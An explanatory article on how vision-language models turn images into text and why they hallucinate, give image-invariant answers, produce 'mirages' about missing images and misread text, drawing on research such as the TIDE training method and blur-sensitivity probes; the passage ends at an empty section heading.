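# Failures of vision-language models: hallucination, repeated answers and misread text

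## How does a vision-language model turn an image into words?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use them to caption photographs, answer questions about charts, transcribe scanned pages and operate software from screenshots. The GPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots all accept images. Some developers publish models that anyone can download and inspect, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma.

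These models tend to fail by describing things an image does not show, giving much the same answer to different images, or returning text that is not on the page. The failures are easy to miss because the wording usually stays fluent. In safety experiments with images, researchers can mistake a model that never read a harmful instruction in a picture for one that refused to follow it.

In this section's example, a user uploads a photograph of a café receipt on a bare wooden table and asks what the customer ordered and what it cost. The receipt lists fish and rice at £9.50, a mint tea at £2.80 and a lemon tart at £4.10, with a total of £16.40.

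### From pixels to vectors

Software first resizes the photograph, by a rule that varies between models. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that is still widely studied, uses a square of 336 pixels a side. Google's Gemma 4 models accept images of varying shape and limit how many vectors can represent each one, with the maximum set between 70 and 1,120, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). In this example, the software shrinks the receipt to 800 by 1,600 pixels. Later stages cannot recover any print that became illegible during resizing.

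Next the model cuts the image into patches. The AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (2026) describes the steps for Qwen3.8, a current open model. Its patches are 16 pixels square, so the receipt is cut into 50 × 100 = 5,000 patches. Each patch is 768 numbers (256 pixels with three colour values each), and a first layer converts these into a vector, a list of numbers that the rest of the network can work on.

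The vision encoder then processes all the patch vectors together. Its layers use self-attention, which updates each vector with a weighted mixture of the others. The network computes the weights from the vectors themselves. The vector for a patch with a few dark strokes can then also reflect the patch's surroundings, for instance that the strokes belong to a digit in a column of prices. Developers often start from an existing encoder. The Qwen Team started from SigLIP-2 for the previous generation (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Encoders of this family learned by matching images to captions, and a caption for this photograph would more likely mention a receipt than the price of the tart.

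A few models skip the encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 takes raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels and passes them to the language model through a single matrix multiplication, with position information added.

### The connector

A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector of a fixed length. The connector converts the encoder's output into vectors of this kind, called visual tokens, so that the language model can use it. The four main connector designs differ in how many vectors they pass on and what information they lose.

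The simplest connector is a projection network. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the original LLaVA, which used a single matrix: H = W · Z, where Z holds the encoder's vectors, W is a matrix that training adjusts, and H holds the visual tokens. Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, replaced the matrix with a two-layer network (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Both versions convert each vector separately, so every patch keeps its own token. The connector in the Qwen models instead joins each block of 2 × 2 neighbouring patches and projects their four vectors into one, so each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) gives the token count for an image of height h and width w as ⌈h/32⌉ × ⌈w/32⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The receipt therefore becomes 50 × 25 = 1,250 tokens. The tokens stay in grid order, which preserves the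 page's layout. Fine print is more likely to be lost, because several small characters can end up in the same vector.

A Q-Former (short for querying transformer) collects information from the whole image instead of converting it patch by patch. It has a fixed set of learned vectors called queries. For each query, the network computes a weight for every encoder vector and returns the weighted mixture, an operation known as cross-attention. *BLIP-2* (2023) introduced the design with 32 queries, so a receipt with three lines and one with sixty both become 32 vectors, and much of the detail in the longer one is lost. For question answering, *BLIP-2* also fed the question into the Q-Former, which steers the queries towards the parts of the image relevant to it.

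Later Q-Formers compress the image less drastically. IBM's *Granite 4.0 3B Vision*, a 2026 model for extracting data from documents, cuts the image into tiles of 384 by 384 pixels and adds a shrunken copy of the whole image. Its Q-Former works inside small windows and reduces each 4 × 4 group of patches to 2 × 2 tokens, which keeps the rough layout. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next version, Granite Vision 4.1, still has Q-Former branches.

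A resampler also uses learned queries, but its network is simpler, a stack of cross-attention steps with a small network after each. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the queries range over the whole image and their outputs no longer correspond to fixed places in it. The language model may receive the figure 4.10 without a clear sign that it was beside the lemon tart. BLIP-2's Q-Former has the same weakness. At least one family of models has dropped the resampler. MiniCPM-V 4.5 used one, but OpenSQZ's *MiniCPM-V 4.6* overview lists a merging connector instead.

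The remaining design keeps the image out of the text sequence. Extra cross-attention layers inside the language model let the text positions draw information from the image vectors. Flamingo, a DeepMind model from 2022, inserts these layers between the language model's own self-attention and feedforward layers, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision (2024) also uses cross-attention. The design saves memory, because image vectors accumulate there when they join the text sequence. Böhle, Royer and colleagues revived it for that reason in *CASA* (2025). They also note that it gives up an advantage of putting image vectors in the sequence, where text and image information can attend to one another fully in every layer. With cross-attention, the image can influence the answer only through the added layers.

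The number of vectors varies a lot, both between designs and within them. Flamingo appears twice below because it uses a resampler to reduce the number of image vectors before its cross-attention layers process them.

| Connector | Older model | Recent model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projection network | LLaVA-1.5: 576 per image | Qwen3.8: one per 32 × 32 pixels, so 1,250 for the receipt |
| Q-Former | BLIP-2: 32 per image | Granite 4.0 3B Vision: 144 per tile |
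| Resampler | Flamingo: 64 per image | *MiniCPM-V 4.5*: 64 for six video frames together |
| Cross-attention layers | Flamingo: the same 64, outside the text sequence | CASA: none in the text sequence |

Except in the cross-attention design, the visual tokens are then placed among the text tokens. In the LLaVA models, according to Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation, the software writes a placeholder into the prompt where the image belongs, expands it into one placeholder per visual token, and then replaces the placeholders with the visual tokens' vectors. For the receipt, the language model receives 1,250 visual tokens and perhaps twenty text tokens for the question. Some models also add image features inside the language model. Qwen3-VL, for example, adds features from the encoder's intermediate layers inside the language model's first three layers.

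### From vectors to words

The language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary (Gemma 4's has 262,000 entries) and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of entry i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting the user can change. The scores depend on the visual tokens, the question, and the text the model has written so far. Software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

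Suppose the model has written "The total was £", and that at a temperature of 1 the next token is "16" with probability 0.55 and "18" with probability 0.30. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "16". Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to its probability, so it would write "18" in about three runs out of ten. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a temperature close to zero makes sampling behave like greedy decoding. IBM sets the temperature to zero in its example code for extracting charts and tables.

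Greedy decoding makes an answer repeatable, but not necessarily correct. If a blurred digit had led the model to give "18" the 0.55 probability, greedy decoding would produce the wrong total on every run. An early error also carries into later steps, because "18" becomes part of the input and the model continues from it as it would from a correct figure.

The model can generate an answer even when the image contributes nothing. At each step it computes p(yₜ | v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the probability of the next token yₜ given the visual tokens v, the question x and the text so far y₁ … yₜ₋₁. If v carries no useful information, because the photograph is blank or the connector lost the printed text, the formula still returns probabilities that add up to one, but they depend only on the question, the text so far and the model's training. This is the language prior, what the model expects the answer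 to be before taking the image into account.

The prior produces good prose because the language model learned to write from text before developers attached an encoder to it. In the first training stage of Qwen3-VL, for example, the developers trained only the connector between the encoder and the language model, keeping both of those frozen. The prior also produces plausible content. If a user asks what a customer ordered in a café, a dish and a price are likely continuations, whatever the photograph shows. A sentence such as "I cannot read this receipt" competes with those continuations at each token, and training does not always favour it, because a lucky guess can score as well as an answer read from the image.

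### Ways to get the receipt wrong

Hallucination is the broadest term for a failure and covers any output that states something the image does not show. The classic case is an invented object. Asked to describe the photograph, the model writes that a pen lies next to the receipt. There is no pen on the table, but people sign receipts, so one would expect a pen there.

A prior override is a more specific failure in which the image shows one thing, the language prior favours another, and the model gives the answer the prior favours. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) gives the example of a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder, which a model may report as a parrot. The first line of the café's receipt could cause a similar error. "Chips" follows "fish and" so often that the model may write "fish and chips" even though the receipt clearly says "fish and rice".

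A mirage is an answer that describes an image the model never received. For example, an upload fails, the language model receives only the question, and it still replies that the customer ordered fish and chips and paid £18.40. The answer is worded as confidently as any other, and the user, who remembers attaching a photograph, has no reason to suspect that it never arrived.

A generic answer avoids error by giving little detail. For example, "This is a restaurant receipt that lists several items and a total" is true of the photograph and of almost any other receipt. An image-invariant answer stays the same when someone replaces the image with others. Answers are often both generic and image-invariant, but a model that answers "£18.40" for every receipt is giving an image-invariant answer that is specific.

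Misread text is the failure that matters most in text extraction, the task of writing out the text visible in an image, also known as optical character recognition (OCR). In *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) set a strict standard that the output should reproduce all the visible text and contain nothing the image doesn't support. Misreading the total of £16.40 as £18.40 fails the second requirement. Leaving out the mint tea fails the first, even though the output contains no false statement.

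Finally, the output can get stuck in a repetition loop. For example, the model might transcribe "Mint tea £2.80" and then repeat that line until it reaches the limit on output length. Each copy becomes part of the input for the next step.

Several of these failures can produce exactly the same words, because some of their names describe the output and others describe its cause. One can call an answer a hallucination, or an amount misread, after comparing the output with the image, but "prior override" and "mirage" are claims about how the model produced the answer. The sentence "The customer ordered fish and chips" may come from a prior override, a failed upload, or a smudge that made the last word illegible, so that the model filled the gap from its prior. Similarly, "£18.40" can be a misread six or a price that the model made up without any receipt. Vankadaru and DuTell make this point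 about overrides, where the answer is fluent whether or not the model used the image, and it also holds for mirages. Checking the photograph can show that the price is wrong, but not why.

A model can have the same problem even when its answer is correct. If the customer had ordered fish and chips, a model that ignored the receipt would still have named the dish correctly. The generic description is correct either way, and one output is not enough to show whether it would have changed with a different photograph.

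The repetition loop is the only failure on this list that a reader can usually spot from the text alone, once it is long enough. A short run of repeated lines is harder to judge because it may be an accurate transcription. For example, some tills print four identical lines when four friends each order a mint tea.

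## Why can a model give the same answer to different images?

### Captions that fit many pictures

Models gave repeated answers before there were chatbots that accept images. The captioning systems of the mid-2010s took only a photograph, with no question, and often wrote the same sentence for dozens of different photographs. Shetty, Rohrbach and colleagues counted these repeats in *Speaking the Same Language* (2017). They ran a captioner close to the best of its time on 5,000 test photographs from COCO, a collection with five human-written captions for each picture. They also built a second version, trained to fool a network that distinguished human captions from machine ones.

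| What the repeated caption describes | Times written, standard training | Times written, second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surfer on a wave | 54 | 20 |
| Toilet and sink in a bathroom | 44 | 1 |
| Batter swinging at a baseball | 37 | 2 |
| Skier on a snowy slope | 29 | 5 |
| Bus parked at the roadside | 20 | 0 |

The repeated captions were mostly correct. The standard version wrote the same sentence for four of the ski photographs, while the second version described a jump over a ramp, a cross-country skier, a turn on a course and a steep slope. The standard version had evidently recognised skiing in all four, so it used the image, but only partly.

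Shetty and colleagues attribute repeated captions to the standard training method, maximum likelihood, which adjusts a model to make the captions people wrote as probable as possible. Suppose 10% of people who see a ski photograph write "a man riding skis down a snow covered slope", and the rest write hundreds of more specific sentences, each written by no more than 1% of people. A perfectly trained model would reproduce those shares, so its most probable caption would be the generic one. The specific sentences change from one ski photograph to the next but the generic one does not, so it can be the most probable caption for all of them.

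The captions people wrote for these datasets were also rather uniform. *What's in a Caption?* (Chan, Myers and colleagues, 2022) found that COCO's captions contain 35,341 different words, but 824 of them make up 90% of the text. It also estimated that a ten-word caption involves only about 3 to 3.5 real choices of word, because the other words follow from what came before. The figure for Wikipedia text is only slightly higher, at 3.7, but 95% of words in the Wikipedia text do not determine the next word, compared with 54% in COCO.

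Scoring methods rewarded generic captions too. Lindh, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Diverse and Meaningful Captions*, point out that a caption can lose marks for correctly calling a flower purple if the human captions don't mention the colour. They further trained a captioner with a contrastive loss, which penalises a caption that matches a similar photograph better than its own. The share of distinct captions rose from 76% to 84%, while the score on CIDEr, a standard measure of overlap with human captions, fell from 1.04 to 0.98. But human judges who compared Shetty and colleagues' two captioners preferred the less repetitive one in 36% of cases and the standard one in 33%.

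Current models can also repeat answers when their training data is narrow. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes a vision-language model that learned to caption radar images from template sentences. When its caption was wrong, it was nearly always a word-for-word copy of another template.

### What the training loss rewards

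Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that ordinary training hardly penalises a model that ignores the picture altogether.

Each training example consists of an image V, a question Q and an answer A. The training loss is

L(θ) = E[−log pθ(A | Q, V)]

where θ stands for the model's adjustable weights and E for the average over examples. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1 pays nothing, and one that gives it a probability of ½ pays one bit.

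No model can push the loss below H(A | Q, V), the conditional entropy. This is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows both the question and the image. Someone who knows only the question faces a larger uncertainty, H(A | Q). The difference between them is the conditional mutual information:

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

It measures how much the image tells about the answer beyond what the question already tells.

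Ahmed and colleagues also define a model's grounding:

G(θ) = E[KL(pθ(· | Q, V) ‖ pθ(· | Q, V′))]

Here V′ is another image for the same question, independent of the first. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero only when they are identical. So G(θ) is zero exactly when the model's answers to every question are image-invariant, meaning that changing the image never changes the answer probabilities.

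Their first proposition says that the best model with zero grounding has a loss only I(A; V | Q) higher than the best model of all. The proof rests on one identity. If the true distribution of answers is p and the model's is r, then

E[−log r(A)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ r)

The last term is never negative and is zero only when r equals p, so the lowest possible loss is H(p), reached when the model matches the true distribution. A model that uses the image can match p(a | q, v) for every question and image, which brings its loss down to H(A | Q, V). A model that ignores the image has to use the same distribution for a question whatever the image shows. Its best choice is p(a | q), which gives a loss of H(A | Q). This is higher than the first model's loss by I(A; V | Q).

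Take a training set that asks of every receipt, "Did the customer pay by card?" Suppose the answer is "yes" for 90% of the receipts and that the receipt always settles the matter, so H(A | Q, V) is zero. The gap is then

H(A | Q) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

The best model that ignores the image gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for every receipt, because "yes" is the correct answer for 90% of them. Under greedy decoding, it therefore answers "yes" every time.

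Chatbots usually give longer replies, and developers commonly average the loss over the tokens of a reply. If only the word about payment in a 100-token reply depends on the image, the gap shrinks to 0.469 / 100, or about 0.005 bits per token. Suppose the other 99 tokens cost one bit each. The average loss is then 0.990 for a model that reads the receipt and 0.995 for one that ignores it, so a developer who watches only the loss would struggle to tell the two models apart.

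The figure of one image-dependent token in a hundred is invented, but most tokens in real replies also don't depend much on the image. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) measured how much each token of a model's reasoning depended on the image, using mathematics problems that put most of their information in a diagram. Only a limited subset of the tokens depended on it strongly, and these tended to be words that nobody could infer without looking at the image.

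The proof also applies to the captioners of 2017. Let S be a rough summary of the image, such as "skiing". The best model that uses only S has a loss of H(A | Q, S), which exceeds the best possible loss by I(A; V | Q, S), the information about A in the details that S omits. If most captions in the training data leave those details out, ignoring them raises the loss only slightly.

Ahmed and colleagues note that the proposition shows only that the loss cannot rule out a model that ignores the image, not that training produces one. Any gap above zero still favours the model that uses the image. They argue that training nonetheless pushes towards ignoring the image, because the language model is already good at predicting text when training begins, which leaves little error for the visual part to correct. This is a hypothesis about training that the proof does not cover.

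### How much the image lowers the loss

In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) measured something close to this gap during training. They computed a model's loss on the same text with the real image and with a plain grey one of the same size, then took the difference. This is not exactly I(A; V | Q), because both losses come from the same model, which never saw the grey image in training. However, using a different document instead of the grey image gave similar results.

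They first trained small models that read raw image patches without a vision encoder. After 40 billion tokens, the real image lowered the loss by 30% to 46% on charts, but by only 6% to 8% on documents and 3% on screenshots. During training, one model's loss on documents fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), yet replacing the image with grey never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats. Nearly all the improvement came from predicting the language better. This supports Ahmed and colleagues' claim that a falling loss is weak evidence that a model uses images.

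The same experiment also counts against a simple reading of their theory. When Ge and colleagues put a pretrained vision encoder in front of the same language network and used the same data, the image lowered the loss by 47% on documents and 52% on screenshots. The images therefore contained useful information that the models without an encoder had failed to extract. So a model can fail to use the image even when using it would greatly lower the loss. The difference was largest for the digits in answers about documents, where seeing the image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only two to three percentage points without it.

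Large models can learn to read without a separate encoder. Ge and colleagues shuffled the patches of document images, which destroys the order of the characters, and measured how much the loss rose. It rose by 0.53 to 0.76 nats for Gemma 4 12B and two other families of encoder-free models, close to the 0.65 to 0.82 nats for recent models with encoders. For the group's own small encoder-free models, it rose by only 0.04 to 0.07 nats.

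Reinforcement learning, which developers often apply after ordinary training, doesn't necessarily stop a model from giving the same answer to different images. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of replies to one question, software scores the final answers, and training strengthens the replies that score above the group's average. In the receipt example, a model that always writes "yes" would produce identical answers that all get the same reward. None would be above average, so the scores wouldn't push the model toward a different answer, even on the receipts where "yes" is wrong.

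In *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, Cho, Park and Park (2026) describe a related weakness in GRPO. It applies the same signal, based on the final answer, to the encoder, the connector and the language model, so a correct guess can reinforce a misreading of the image. They instead trained the encoder on separate questions about what is visible, such as the length marked on one side of a triangle. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.0% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 42.0% with GRPO. The gain is modest, and a benchmark average cannot show how much of it came from answers that depend more on the image.

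### When there is no valid image

Ahmed and colleagues' second proposition concerns inputs that ordinary training leaves out. They describe training data in which every question comes with an image it is about. The loss is an average over those pairs, so it doesn't depend on what the model does with a blank image, an unrelated image or no image. Two models that agree on every training pair have the same loss, even if they treat a failed upload differently. The model still returns probabilities for such an input, so something other than this loss has to determine them.

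Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model averages over the images it would expect for the question:

pθ(a | q, ∅) = ∫ pθ(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ pθ(a | q, v*)

The symbol ∅ stands for the missing image, p̂(v | q) for the model's learned distribution over the images that go with question q, and v* for the most likely of those images. The approximation holds when one kind of image is much more likely than the others. Suppose p̂(v | q) gives a probability of 0.8 to café receipts that list fish and chips, and the model names that dish with probability 0.95 when shown such a receipt and 0.01 when shown any other. With no receipt, it names fish and chips with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.762. Fish and chips is also the answer it would most likely give if it were shown a typical receipt.

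Only the first half of this argument has been proved. The assumption in the second half does explain why mirages lean towards alarming diagnoses, as the Stanford study that named them found. People tend to collect and publish medical scans that show something notable, so the likeliest scan for a medical question shows disease. But a model could produce the same pattern by pairing questions with common answers, without forming anything like an image. Only evidence from inside the network could distinguish the two explanations.

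If training never settled how a model should respond to a blank or wrong image, the model may either invent an answer or decline, and small changes in wording should affect which it does. Ahmed and colleagues found this effect in the released version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025. When given questions with blank or wrong images, it answered as if the image were valid in 44.7% of cases. That rose to 89.9% when the model was instructed to answer directly and without explanation, and fell to 31.2% when it was instructed to rely on the visual evidence.

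### Training models to decline

To change this behaviour, Ahmed and colleagues devised a training method called TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence). Stage 1 trains only the connector, to match a question to the correct image among five candidates. Stage 2 adjusts the language model through a small set of added weights. It presents each training question four times: with its valid image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain, and a wrong image from another domain. The model is trained to give the normal answer for the valid image and to decline to answer for the other three, for instance because the image is blank.

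The 3,000 training questions and 1,000 final test questions came from ten domains, including X-rays, microscopy, scanned documents and text in photographs. No test image or question appeared in training. GPT-5.5 judged each reply using a caption of the image the model had received. It counted a reply to a blank or wrong image as a mirage unless the reply pointed out the problem or described what the image showed. "Mirage" is therefore used more broadly here than for answers given when no image was provided.

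Ahmed and colleagues applied TIDE to ten base models. They trained three of these more than once with different random seeds, which made 15 configurations. The mirage rate fell in all of them, from between 0.450 and 0.882 to between 0.029 and 0.181. Llama 3.2 Vision, which keeps the image out of the text sequence, improved as well, from 0.706 to 0.122. The average over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows where the problem persisted:

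| Input | Error | Before TIDE | After TIDE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank image | mirage | 0.739 | 0.004 |
| Wrong image, other domain | mirage | 0.237 | 0.035 |
| Wrong image, same domain | mirage | 0.375 | 0.244 |
| Valid image | declines to answer | 0.026 | 0.148 |

Most of the remaining mirages occurred with X-rays of the wrong patient, which look much like X-rays of the right one. A black rectangle, by contrast, is easy to spot without reading the question.

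The drawback is what Ahmed and colleagues call false abstention, a refusal to answer about a valid image. As the last row of the table shows, it ranged from 0.035 to 0.250 over the four Qwen2.5-VL-7B runs, and from 0.026 to 0.443 over all 15 configurations. The headline figure of 0.029 is less impressive because it comes from the InternVL3-8B run that declined 0.443 of the valid images, and that model's accuracy on valid images fell from 0.529 to 0.359. Much of the variation between runs is in how readily the model declines to answer, which a developer can adjust afterwards. Ahmed and colleagues lowered the score of the first token of the declining sentences in one run, which cut false abstention from 0.292 to 0.100 but raised the mirage rate from 0.060 to 0.103.

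Two checks make the overall reduction more credible. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 0.380 to 0.052 and accuracy barely changed. Human annotators also labelled 420 replies. By their labels, the rate was 0.394 for the released model and 0.118 for the trained model, compared with 0.448 and 0.139 by the GPT-5.5 judge. The judge overcounted mirages, but the improvement was similar by both measures.

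Ahmed and colleagues came close to TIDE's results with a simpler remedy, using the image-text matcher SigLIP to reject poor matches before Qwen2.5-VL-7B could answer. This filter reached the same mirage rate as one of the TIDE runs, 0.060, with slightly less false abstention but lower accuracy on valid images (0.384 against 0.454).

### Which part of the theory the experiments support

If the first proposition explains mirages, they should be most common where seeing the image improves accuracy least. Ahmed and colleagues measured the mirage rate and the accuracy gain in each domain, but on different models. They averaged the accuracy gain over five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The mirage rates come from a smaller preliminary study of the released Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

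| Domain | Question format | Accuracy gained from the image | Mirage rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedXpertQA (medical exams) | multiple choice | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | multiple choice | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | multiple choice | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Video-MMMU (video frames) | mostly multiple choice | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | multiple choice | 0.13 | 0.63 |
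| PathVQA (pathology) | yes/no and open | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| VQA-RAD (chest X-rays) | yes/no and open | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| InfographicVQA | open | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | mostly open | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | mostly open | 0.77 | 0.14 |

The table gives only weak support for the first proposition. The mirage rates appear to fit the prediction, but the five domains with the highest rates are also the five that use multiple choice, and among the other five the rate is barely related to the gain. A list of options may itself lead the model to pick one. Ahmed and colleagues had the same problem when they compared the gain with how often the five models answered without an image. The two were correlated overall, but the correlation almost disappeared when multiple-choice and open questions were considered separately.

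The second proposition does better. Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Stage 2 alone and varied which examples it included:

| Training examples | Mirage rate | False abstention | Accuracy on valid images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (released model) | 0.447 | 0.016 | 0.490 |
| Valid images only | 0.964 | 0.000 | 0.562 |
| Valid and blank | 0.611 | 0.000 | 0.590 |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 0.128 | 0.264 | 0.472 |
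| All four kinds | 0.061 | 0.222 | 0.518 |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 0.773 | 0.004 | 0.568 |

Training on valid images alone made the model more accurate but almost erased its tendency to object to a bad image, as expected if nothing in the loss preserves that tendency. The target answers had a median length of three tokens, so the model may also have learned to reply in a few words and leave out any caveat, which could explain part of the drop in objections. The direct-answer instruction had nearly the same effect on the released model without any training.

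The remaining rows show that the model learned little beyond the kinds of input it was trained on. Adding blank images eliminated mirages on blank images but left the rate on wrong images at 0.916. Training the model to refuse didn't help much by itself either. In the last row, the model learned to decline questions that no picture could answer, such as who took the photograph, but still produced mirages on most blank and wrong images. It needed examples in which the image was the reason to decline. Wrong images picked at random worked as well as matched ones (0.058), so these examples did not have to be carefully chosen.

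Ahmed and colleagues also have a theorem about how to repair the loss itself. For a question q with answer a, they score each candidate image vₖ by how much it raises the probability of the answer compared with a blank image:

A(vₖ) = log pθ(a | q, vₖ) − log pθ(a | q, ∅)

The added loss is −log[exp A(v₀) / Σₖ exp A(vₖ)], where v₀ is the correct image and the sum runs over all K candidates. A model that ignores the image gives every candidate the same score, so its loss is log K, the same as picking one at random. The best model that uses the image has a lower loss whenever I(A; V | Q) is above zero. By the theorem, therefore, no model that ignores the image can minimise the ordinary loss and the added loss together.

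When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with this contrast alone, the mirage rate barely moved, from 0.759 to 0.718. (These rates are higher than the others for this model because they come from a stricter judge that read only the reply.) The training had done what it was designed to do. On a sample of 64 training questions, the share in which the correct image scored highest rose from 75% to 94%. The formula shows why this didn't carry over to mirages. The blank-image term is the same for every candidate and cancels:

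exp A(v₀) / Σₖ exp A(vₖ) = pθ(a | q, v₀) / Σₖ pθ(a | q, vₖ)

So the contrast gives the model no instruction about what to do with a blank image, and it never offers declining as an option.

This result doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem describes the joint minimum of two losses and the test adjusted only the connector, for only 300 steps. The theorem also doesn't cover the contrast in TIDE's Stage 1, which compares images with the question and doesn't use the answer. Stage 1 alone raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 0.450 to 0.726. In two runs of the same model, Stage 2 alone did almost as well as both stages together (0.061 against 0.060, and 0.156 against 0.141), with less false abstention each time. On this evidence, the improvement came from the examples with blank and wrong images, and the contrast contributed little or nothing.

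Grounding and the mirage rate also concern different failures. Tests of grounding compare a model's answers across valid images, while the mirage rate counts answers to invalid ones, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A model might read every receipt correctly and still invent an order when the upload fails. A model can also learn to decline invalid images without getting noticeably better at using valid ones. On HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.562 before TIDE and 0.567 after it, a difference within sampling error. For repeated answers to valid images, the more relevant training result is still Lindh and colleagues' contrastive loss, which made captions more varied but left about one in six a duplicate.

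## Does the model fail to see the evidence, or see it and not use it?

A model that answers "fish and chips" for the café receipt may have lost the word "rice" during resizing, or in the encoder or connector. Or the visual tokens may still distinguish "rice" from "chips", but the language model writes the dish that its prior makes more likely. A sharper image or a better encoder can recover the lost information in the first case, but would do little in the second, where the information already reaches the language model and goes unused.

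### Probes, blurs and swaps

A linear probe tests whether information is present. Researchers record the vector h that a network computes at some layer for many inputs, and train a simple classifier on those vectors, for example

p(rice) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The weights w and b belong to the classifier, not the model. If the classifier can tell "rice" from "chips" on new images, then h contains information that distinguishes them. A related tool, the logit lens, needs no training. The model's output layer normally turns the last vector into scores for words. The logit lens applies that layer to a vector from an earlier layer, which shows the word the model would favour if it stopped there.

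Neither tool shows that the answer depends on the information. To test that, researchers have to change something and watch the output. They can change the image, for instance by blurring the line that names the dish, or change activations, the vectors inside the network. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) applies this to two prompts about one image, such as a picture of a blue strawberry. One prompt leads the model to answer from the picture and the other from what it knows about strawberries. If copying one component's activation from the first run into the second changes the answer from "red" to "blue", the answer depends on something in that component. In ablation, a simpler method, researchers delete an activation or replace it with its average.

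### Blurring the part that matters

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, combined a blur with a probe. Software took the main noun from each question, such as "spoon" in "Is there a spoon in the image?", found the best match in the picture and blurred it. The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) measures how far the answer moved:

VSI = KL(f(· | x, q) ‖ f(· | x_σ, q))

Here f(· | x, q) is the model's probability distribution for the next token, given image x and question q, and x_σ is the image with the relevant region blurred. KL is the same divergence that Ahmed and colleagues used to define grounding. Zhang counts a sample as insensitive when the index is below 0.05, so a sample can count as insensitive even if the blur changes the probabilities slightly. For example, if the blur lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.8, the index would be 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2)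 ≈ 0.037.

Zhang tested six open models on three benchmarks. POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, MMVP covers details that separate similar-looking images, and HallusionBench includes many charts and diagrams. Depending on the model and benchmark, 40% to 97% of samples were insensitive. The models still made some use of the images. In a control test of Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 samples, blurring the relevant region left 41.5% of samples below the cutoff, but blurring the whole image left only 6%.

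Zhang tested whether the models' vision encoders detected the blur, using 83 images on which Qwen3-VL was insensitive to it. For each of the six models, Zhang trained a linear probe to tell blurred images from clean ones using the vision encoder's output. The probes reached accuracies of 0.72 to 0.79, where guessing would give 0.5, but the models' top token changed on only 2% to 11% of the same images. On images where the blur affected Qwen3-VL's output, probe accuracy was 0.86 to 0.91 and the top token changed more often. Zhang concludes that the encoders detect a change that the language models don't use in their answers.

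The probe's success doesn't show that the encoder had captured the evidence for the answer, because a probe can detect blur from missing fine detail even if nothing in the vector identifies a spoon. Zhang also summarises the result as probe accuracy minus the share of changed answers, which comes to between 0.66 and 0.71. That overstates the gap, because a probe that had learned nothing would still score 0.5.

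A model is also sometimes right to keep its answer after part of the image is blurred. POPE includes questions about objects that are absent from the photograph, yet the software found a region to blur for more than 97% of POPE questions. It must therefore sometimes have blurred something irrelevant, and a model that still answers "no" is then right. Any model would look insensitive on such questions, which may partly explain why different models tended to be insensitive to the same samples (the average rank correlation was 0.40). Zhang attributes this overlap to the way developers pretrain vision encoders.

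Insensitivity to image changes predicts errors only in some settings. With Qwen3-VL on POPE, the error rate was 10.5% in the least sensitive fifth of samples and zero in the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, the order reversed, with error rates of 15% in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive. Among answers that had not degenerated into repeated tokens, the model's confidence was the best predictor of errors in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The sensitivity index did best with Qwen2.5-VL-32B on multiple-choice science questions, using a blur of the whole image. In that test, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a lower index than a randomly chosen right one 87% of the time, but there were only 46 questions.

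### Finding the right answer inside the network

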